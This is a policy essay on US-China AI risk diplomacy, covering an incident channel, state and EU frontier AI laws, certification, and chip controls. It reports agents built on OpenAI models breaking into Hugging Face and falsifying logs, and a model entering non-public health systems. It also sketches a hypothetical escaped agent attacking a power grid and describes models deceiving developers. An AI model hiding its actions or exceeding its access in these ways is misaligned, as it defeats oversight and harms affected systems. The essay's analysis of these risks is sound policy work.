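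Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, describes the purpose of the dialogue in one sentence, as exchanging views on risks and benefits. China's summary added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

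The first exchange seems to have taken place during the September trade talks, which China's commerce ministry said included the first AI dialogue between China and the US (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later they had not announced a separate date for the exchange due in November, and China's public summary had not mentioned testing (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session since.

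On television the following day, Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding that differ in meaning. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. The first version would apply to ships' defensive systems, some of which already needed no human decision when CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, examined the risk of AI accidents. A general could satisfy the third by approving a campaign and leaving every later strike to machines.

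Xi's published remarks were broader and vaguer. He said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026)). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. By the end of the month, neither government had published rules or a way to check them (Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

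| Commitment | In writing | Only in officials' remarks | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments: people control the decision to use them | Nothing further | AI's role in warning, targeting and advice |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both: talks on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November | US: testing of models and human judgment are on the agenda | Regular schedule, agreed agenda |
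| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both: they will set one up | US: prompt warning of serious incidents | Staff, threshold, what happens after a warning |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | China: AI should stay under human control, with no mention of military limits | US: a person takes part in any major operation | "Major", "involved", means of checking |

Between Lima and Shenzhen, the promise widened from nuclear weapons to all major operations but became much less firm. Both governments published the Lima version, while one cabinet member described the Shenzhen version in an interview. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could at least agree on one sentence for both governments' summaries.

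### How an incident channel would work

Recent accidents show how a crisis might start. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

Suppose an American company loses control of a similar agent, and it gets into the computers of a Chinese power grid. Some of those computers also serve a military command network. Chinese defenders see an intruder with American IP addresses and falsified logs, in the systems they would expect the United States to attack at the start of a war. Their automated defences hit back. American officials, who don't know about the agent, see an unprovoked attack.

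Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* how such an exchange could turn nuclear. Military and civilian systems are often entangled, and the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

With a working channel, events might go as follows:

1. **The company tells its own government.** This is the step most likely to fail. Al-Sayed points out that some recent incidents came to light only because companies chose to report them.
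2. **Officials decide whether to warn China.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. In this case Triolo's trigger produces a warning while the lights are still on, and Chan's may produce one only after they go out.
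3. **They send a short technical notice.** It gives the time of the escape, the networks affected, the agent's addresses and whatever is known about stopping it. Karson and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest that the State Department could send it, with help from the US government's AI testing centre, to China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator.
4. **Chinese technicians compare the notice with their own logs.** If it matches, they block the agent, stop the automated response and tell their leaders that the intrusion was probably an accident.
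5. **Both sides confirm that the incident is over.** They can then exchange a fuller account of what went wrong.

China would have good reason to doubt a notice that only expresses regret and calls the attack an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. But the notice can also include things a real attacker would want to keep, such as the passwords the agent has stolen or a command that shuts it down. If these work, Chinese technicians can end the intrusion themselves. A government that wanted the attack to succeed would be foolish to give China the means to stop it.

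Speed is the next difficulty. The two countries' Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. This delay is less damaging for a written warning than for a phone call, because the warning can be effective without a reply, provided it reaches technicians who have permission to act on it.

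A channel could also make a crisis worse. Once it exists, China may expect a warning of every accident and treat silence as evidence that an attack is deliberate. But Washington might be silent only because the company hasn't noticed the escape, or hasn't admitted it. Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they would start work on the channel now because both it and the reporting systems will take time to build. They are probably right, but the governments should agree from the beginning not to treat silence as evidence that an attack is deliberate.

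### Advance notice and joint research

Advance notice can prevent some false alarms. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Governments could do the same before large exercises with autonomous drones or cyber agents. Keeping an exercise secret has some military value, but the other side often needs to know only the location and time.

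It would be harder to get rivals to give notice of large training runs, because the size and timing of a run indicate how fast a developer is moving, and the leading country has more to reveal. Trump's remark about not opening up suggests his administration would refuse, at least for now. Notice of military exercises looks like the better place to start.

The same problem is more acute in joint research, because knowledge that makes AI safer may also make it more capable. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics that both countries already care about. They read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages, labelled each passage by the risk or remedy it discussed, and rated how much the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category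 of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on topics such as the need to tell users how an AI system works.

Overlap shows which topics the two sides could discuss and understand each other, but sharing information about a topic can be unsafe even when both countries are interested in it. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force.

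Some of these topics would give away more than others. A common form for reporting incidents, or a shared definition of "loss of control", reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model. General methods for judging whether a test is reliable also seem fairly safe to share. The tests themselves can be riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain part of the recipe, and a test of hacking skill shows which attacks the testers know about. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably is riskier still, because it makes them more useful for almost everything, including war. In EconoTimes, Chan advises starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, and the reporting form and the shared definition fit that advice best.

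Governments may welcome some leaks. Former US officials argue that safety talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good argument to use in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know very little to the talks.

Rivals can also help each other without planning to. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the American models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish defence from attack. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, a freely available Chinese model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A narrow project on helping defenders get past such refusals would be useful in both countries, though the participants would have to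 make sure attackers couldn't use the results.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of small steps usually hope they will lead to larger agreements. Guerra (2025) describes human control of nuclear weapons as a modest but significant entry point for wider arms control talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. On this view, officials who work together on something easy learn each other's vocabulary and find out whether the other side keeps its word, and can then attempt something difficult. Sceptics reply that an easy agreement lets leaders announce that they have dealt with the danger, after which the public loses interest and the difficult agreement is never reached.

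The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 supports both arguments. In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people in many countries, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent years negotiating a ban on all testing. They failed mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. So the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect cheating from outside the others' territory.

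Larger agreements followed, including the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1974 limit on the size of underground tests. But the two superpowers moved their testing underground, and each conducted roughly twice as many tests after the 1963 partial test ban as before it. Fallout had been the public's main objection, and most people stopped objecting once it was gone. A ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never taken effect.

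The partial treaty is hard to blame for all of this. The negotiators turned to it after the full ban had already failed, so they gave up little that they could have had in 1963. They may have given up a better chance at a full ban a few years later, if public anger had kept growing. Even so, the treaty was worth having whether or not anything followed, because it greatly reduced the fallout people breathed and ate.

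Washington's hotlines to Beijing have been less successful. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a collision between military aircraft near the island of Hainan in 2001, calls on the hotline went unanswered. The Defense Telephone Link lay dormant during the crises over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. Karson and Koh's account shows that in more than twenty years, having a line did not establish a habit of answering it, let alone lead to a larger agreement.

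The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 have lasted much better. Al-Sayed writes that the American and Russian centres still offer a secure link around the clock. They were used every day because they carried the notices that arms control agreements required. Here the larger agreements sustained the small step, which is the opposite of what the usual argument predicts. An AI channel has no treaty requiring such notices, so its designers would have to give it regular work. Karson and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies. They also propose civilian hosts, who they think would be less exposed to political quarrels than the armed forces.

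Whether a small step relieves pressure for a larger one probably depends on whether it hides the harm people were worried about. Underground testing hid it. An incident channel could too, if the two governments used it to settle accidents privately and the public never learned how often developers lost control of their systems. The governments could avoid this by publishing a summary of each incident once publication was safe, though both would be reluctant to do it.

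The Shenzhen understanding carries more of this risk than the channel does. It lets both presidents say that people remain in charge of war, but creates no office, definition or duty that a later agreement could use. A channel needs technical staff, a shared idea of what counts as an incident, and companies that report to their governments. A treaty to cap or halt AI would need all of these too. MIRI's own route to a halt begins with a joint promise and advance notice.

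No larger agreement is ready to sign either. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. People who want a treaty therefore lose little by supporting the channel now. The greater risk for them is that a leader will cite the channel after the next serious accident as a reason to do nothing else.

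## Laws that bind a country's own developers

An incident channel between the US and China can carry only what companies have told their governments, and domestic law determines whether companies have to report anything. Many people who want commitments on AI would therefore start with domestic law. A legislature can pass a law without a rival country's consent, and a court can fine a company that breaks it, which no international body can do to an AI developer today.

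A smaller government can also act when a larger one won't. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law on frontier AI in July 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

Domestic laws also build expertise that a later treaty would need. MIRI's draft halt and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both rely on inspectors who understand how developers train models, and few governments employ any. New York may soon have some, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator and charges its costs to large developers. Every three months, those developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An official who had read two years of these summaries would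 be far more useful to treaty negotiators than one who was new to the subject.

Some of the benefit would have come without the law. According to the same act, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. The law adds most by covering developers that publish little and by making it harder for the others to stop publishing when competition intensifies.

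### What the law requires now

California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025, and its governor called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

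| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Models offered in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Document the model and summarise its training data. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
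| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight | As above | December 2027 for most uses, delayed from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
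| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data and control output. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
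| US Executive Order 14409 | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | None, though developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access | None | Signed June 2026, with the framework completed in August |

The EU's delay has a limited effect on frontier developers, because it postponed rules on particular uses of AI and left the duties on general-purpose models in force. Those duties are the toughest in the table for frontier developers. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and its fines rise with the company's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $300 million. In New York, its fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, which is 0.01 per cent of its revenue. The state originally planned fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act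 to Align More Closely with California*.

The American state laws work mainly by holding a developer to its own plan, called a framework. The framework describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them and what it does if it finds them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived online copy of the law, lists ten subjects that the framework must address, but the law lets the developer decide how much to promise on each. The developer can be fined for breaking its promises or for making a materially false statement about them.

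Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

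China's measures cover services offered to the public and exempt research that a company doesn't release. A company must satisfy the regulator before it launches a new chatbot, largely about the chatbot's answers on politics, but the measures would not cover a dangerous model that the company kept for its own use. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but has not passed one yet.

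Under the American federal scheme, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a covered model before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

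The scheme seems to be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. While officials were still writing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for the first two weeks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. This is the only regime in the table with no duties or penalties, yet officials have taken models off the market under it, which the state laws don't let officials do on safety grounds.

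As a commitment, though, the federal scheme is worth little. Other countries can't match a standard they haven't seen, and the White House can change it without telling anyone. De Mooy suggests following the example of export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. It could publish a threshold for AI models in the same way.

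Congress may yet pass a firmer law. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would still apply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes, and the president could veto the bill. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that a similar but milder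 state bill was "unfixable", and the bill failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### How national rules could become international

National rules can spread without any agreement between countries. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to run several versions of its product. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, and *International AI Institutions* mentions Californian and Beijing versions of it. In AI, the effect should be stronger for rules about training, testing and security than for rules about what a chatbot may do. A developer can quickly switch off a feature for European users, but it can't train the same model to different standards for different markets.

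Another route is mutual recognition, under which one country's regulator accepts another's tests instead of repeating them. The United States and the EU already do this for inspections of medicine factories. Developers would save time, and a government whose tests nobody accepted would have a reason to improve them.

Some American states accept compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with their own requirements. Illinois will treat a developer that complies with a suitable federal rule as complying with state law, but only if the federal rule requires incident reports and independent audits that are roughly as strict as its own. California and New York offer the same for incident reports alone. A legislature could extend such a clause to foreign laws, and the strictness test would keep the clause from lowering the state's own standard.

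Mutual recognition only makes sense if two institutes that test the same model get similar results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes exists partly to make this happen. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and a year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, partly to learn how differences in method affect the results. These are sensible subjects to practise on, but agreement on them would not show that the institutes could agree on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

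The network's two larger problems are that China is not a member and that the institutes mostly rely on companies' permission to test models. Tanner and colleagues note that the American institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But none of the three state laws requires a developer to give a foreign tester access to its models. Conner also asks whether the unpublished federal framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the other institutes could lose early access to most of the important models.

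Certification of whole jurisdictions would put more pressure on governments. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed it for civilian AI in 2023, borrowing from the way international bodies oversee aviation, shipping and banking. It would work roughly like this:

1. A group of countries agrees on minimum standards, for example that developers must test large models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft. They set up an international organisation to apply the standards.
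2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them. The organisation doesn't license or inspect companies itself.
3. The organisation audits the governments. Its staff read the law, check that the regulator has enough money, experts and legal power, and examine a sample of its cases to see whether it acts on what it finds.
4. If a country passes, the organisation certifies it. If it fails, the organisation lists the faults and sets a deadline for correcting them.
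5. Members refuse some kinds of trade with countries that remain uncertified. They could block AI services from those countries, and products made with AI there, and stop selling them advanced chips.
6. A country that corrects its faults gets its certificate and its trade back.

The mechanism gives companies a reason to lobby for regulation. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator no longer met the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the administration restored Mexico's safety rating. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's failure, so they had a strong reason to want their government to fix it. An AI company in an uncertified country would be in the same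 position.

Certification also keeps most secrets inside the country, because foreign auditors would examine how a government supervises its developers and would rarely need to see a model. For rivals who fear that inspections are a cover for spying, this is an advantage over the MIRI draft, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's facilities. But the auditors would have to trust much of what the national regulator showed them.

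The trade penalty is harder to enforce. A border official can turn away a crate of chips, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Anyone can also download a model that its developer has published. Members could more easily block paid AI services, because these come from a few known companies.

The scheme is also harder to enforce against large countries. A club that included the EU and Japan could put great pressure on a small country, but if the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American AI to punish it, and few would. The scheme is therefore better at stopping developers from fleeing to lax countries than at bringing in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It would go well with an understanding between those two countries but could not easily replace one.

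### Would developers leave?

Certification partly answers the objection companies raise to almost every national rule, that development will move elsewhere. Even without certification, a company that wants to keep its customers gains little by moving. New York's law covers models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai but kept serving New York would still owe the state the same reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means every major developer in the world.

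A developer could also give up its customers in places with strict laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of the stricter states. He was most concerned about smaller businesses, which the frontier laws mostly don't cover. But large companies do sometimes stay out of a market. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulators.

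Moving helps a developer most when it never sells the model. The RAISE Act would not apply to a model that a company trained and used only outside New York, to speed up its own research. Most of the EU's duties would probably not apply either, because they depend on a company offering its model in Europe. This gap is serious because a powerful model that only its makers can use may be the first sign of danger. Moving a research programme abroad is expensive, but moving it to another American state costs much less, and only a federal law would stop developers from avoiding the rules that way.

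The separate fear of losing ground to foreign rivals depends mostly on delay. In the invented example of countries A and B, A's restraint did harm because A stopped for six months while B carried on. The state laws don't make anyone stop. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford the staff to write it. Anthropic lost 19 days to the export-control order, which is longer than any wait the state laws impose.

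CCIA's estimate of the cost of state rules is much larger. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 were enacted in 2025 alone, so it provides almost no evidence about three laws for the largest developers.

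Foreign competitors are also regulated. Chinese companies need their own regulator's approval before they launch a chatbot at home, and the American state laws cover them if their models are large enough and people in those states can use them. But many of their models are too small to be covered. DeepSeek's R1 used about a twenty-fifth of the compute at which the laws apply. Higher compliance costs would therefore favour such rivals somewhat, and mandatory tests before release would favour them more than reporting requirements do. This is a reason to keep tests short and seek mutual recognition early.

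### Does disclosure reach the gravest risks?

People who fear losing control of AI tend to think these laws require too little. In California, a developer that concluded its new model had a one in ten chance of escaping its control could publish that conclusion and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed the release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such rule.

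The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical incident. Two involve death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents falsified logs, apparently hurt nobody, so it would not count as any of these. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A state official could argue that the break-in met this definition, but a company lawyer could dispute whether almost every term in it applied.

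This was partly the California Legislature's choice. According to its own analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definitions of some incidents to those that cause actual harm, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and kept risk assessments of internal models from the public.

Holding companies to their own frameworks can even discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that promises to stop training at the first sign of deception risks a fine if it carries on, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing. Illinois's auditors could expose the weaker promise, but they couldn't order the company to strengthen it.

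Defenders can reply that these laws will give officials information they would otherwise have missed. The summaries on internal use cover models the public has never seen, including cases where a model might evade its overseers. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. A government that receives such a warning may have other powers to act on it, as Anthropic's 19 days off the market showed.

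States can also expand or weaken these laws after passing them. New York's office may require further reports, including after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California must review each year whether its definitions still fit frontier models. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

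Disclosure is worth requiring, even though the critics are right that it won't stop a reckless developer. It costs little, and officials can't enforce a stricter rule on models they know nothing about. The most useful amendment would be a duty to report near misses, such as an escape the developer contained in time. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA since 1976. A similar rule for AI wouldn't delay releases, and it would have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

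## The case against binding limits

The Trump administration accepts that AI has dangers. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed care, VOA reported. He argues that the United States leads in AI, that the leader will gain enormously, and that binding limits would give up that lead. Other opponents add that honest countries would obey a limit while their rivals cheated, that rules written early preserve early mistakes, and that delay means more deaths and slower growth.

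### The American position since September

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", according to the extract in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He also dismissed people who warn about AI as the same people who warn about climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). But he did propose handling the dangers by having the Justice Department watch the industry closely and law enforcement "rein things in if we have to".

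This policy punishes companies after they do wrong instead of setting limits beforehand. It works reasonably well for fraud or careless handling of data, because a court can fine the company and compensate the victims, but it would be useless after an irreversible accident.

Trump's position in November is less clear. VOA reported that he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation in his Shenzhen speech, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported that he opposed any form of "robust" regulation. Only the first wording would allow a firm American law. A day later he justified the "joint guardrails" planned with Xi by saying that the technology "may be too super", but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

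At home, the administration has an AI accord with leading companies. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Illinois won't require an outside audit until 2028, so the accord could lead to one a year earlier. But the accord covers only companies that chose to sign, and some of its wording is noncommittal. For example, a committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

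Trump therefore seems willing to accept audits, voluntary standards and direct deals with Xi. He still opposes international bodies and anything that would slow American developers.

### What a lead is good for

The administration predicts on its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and become richer and more secure. According to The Straits Times, Bessent argues more narrowly that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A defender with the better model can find the holes in its own software before attackers do, and close them.

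That argument is good for cyberattacks by other people, but much weaker for the danger that developers lose control of their own models, because a country can lead in capability without leading in safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models. Kovac notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the companies responsible for the American lead, have called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology.

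A lead in AI can improve safety if the leading country uses some of it for testing. A country with a 12-month lead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be six months ahead. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps by two, but also that it was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News). If he means it, the lead will bring Americans wealth and influence but no extra time for testing.

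Supporters of his policy can answer that nobody knows how long the lead is. MIRI put it at about six months in late 2025, and a six-month pause would use up a lead of that length. This is a fair reason to keep any pause short, and to measure the lead carefully before pausing.

### Rules that bind only the honest

In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why cheating on AI limits would be hard to catch. (Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Nuclear weapons depend on a few specialised facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing. To find out what a data centre was for, an inspector would therefore have to look into a country's military and commercial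 secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

A treaty could also bind the United States more tightly than China. If the United States secretly broke a limit, an employee might well tell a reporter or a member of Congress. A Chinese employee would have far fewer ways to expose a violation.

All this counts against limits that nobody can check, and how much countries can check is a separate question. Vaynman and Volpe still propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The proposal would not cap anyone's capabilities, which may make it easier for opponents of limits to accept, but it also would not reduce the danger from civilian superintelligence.

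### Early mistakes and lost years

Lawmakers who write rules early have to guess what will matter later. The compute thresholds that American and European officials chose in 2023 and 2024 were soon too high to cover DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model. A legislature can correct a badly chosen threshold fairly quickly, but changing a treaty may require the consent of every member, including any that benefit from the mistake.

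The EU had to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, which suggests that it wrote them too soon, but also shows that binding rules can be delayed. Having no rules causes problems too. The United States had no federal law on frontier models in the summer of 2026, so officials had to use an export-control order against Anthropic. A company might prefer a clumsy rule that it can read in advance to an order like that. The worry about early mistakes is strongest against permanent treaties with fixed numbers, and quite weak against a reporting law that a legislature reviews every year.

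People who favour a halt usually pay too little attention to the benefits it would delay. Suppose that more advanced AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and that a limit delays them by one year. A million people would then die whom the treatments would have saved. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000.

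Optimists expect much more from superintelligence than that. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, and a ten-year halt would have to cut it by 7.5 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5 per cent should therefore reject even a one-year delay, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent could accept one that removed about a thirteenth of the risk.

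These sums leave out a great deal. Faster growth would lift people out of poverty as well as save lives, which strengthens the case against delay. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to them will tolerate much longer delays. Still, the sums show that a person can take the risk seriously and oppose a long halt. They are not a reason to oppose short tests or incident reports, which cause very little delay.

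### Limits on rivals: chip controls

Opponents of binding limits still support some binding rules. The main commitment they favour is legally enforceable controls on the chips that China can buy and, since November 2026, on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
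| 2023 | Stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
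| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and added licence requirements for five more countries | Tighter |

The January 2026 change appears in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls.

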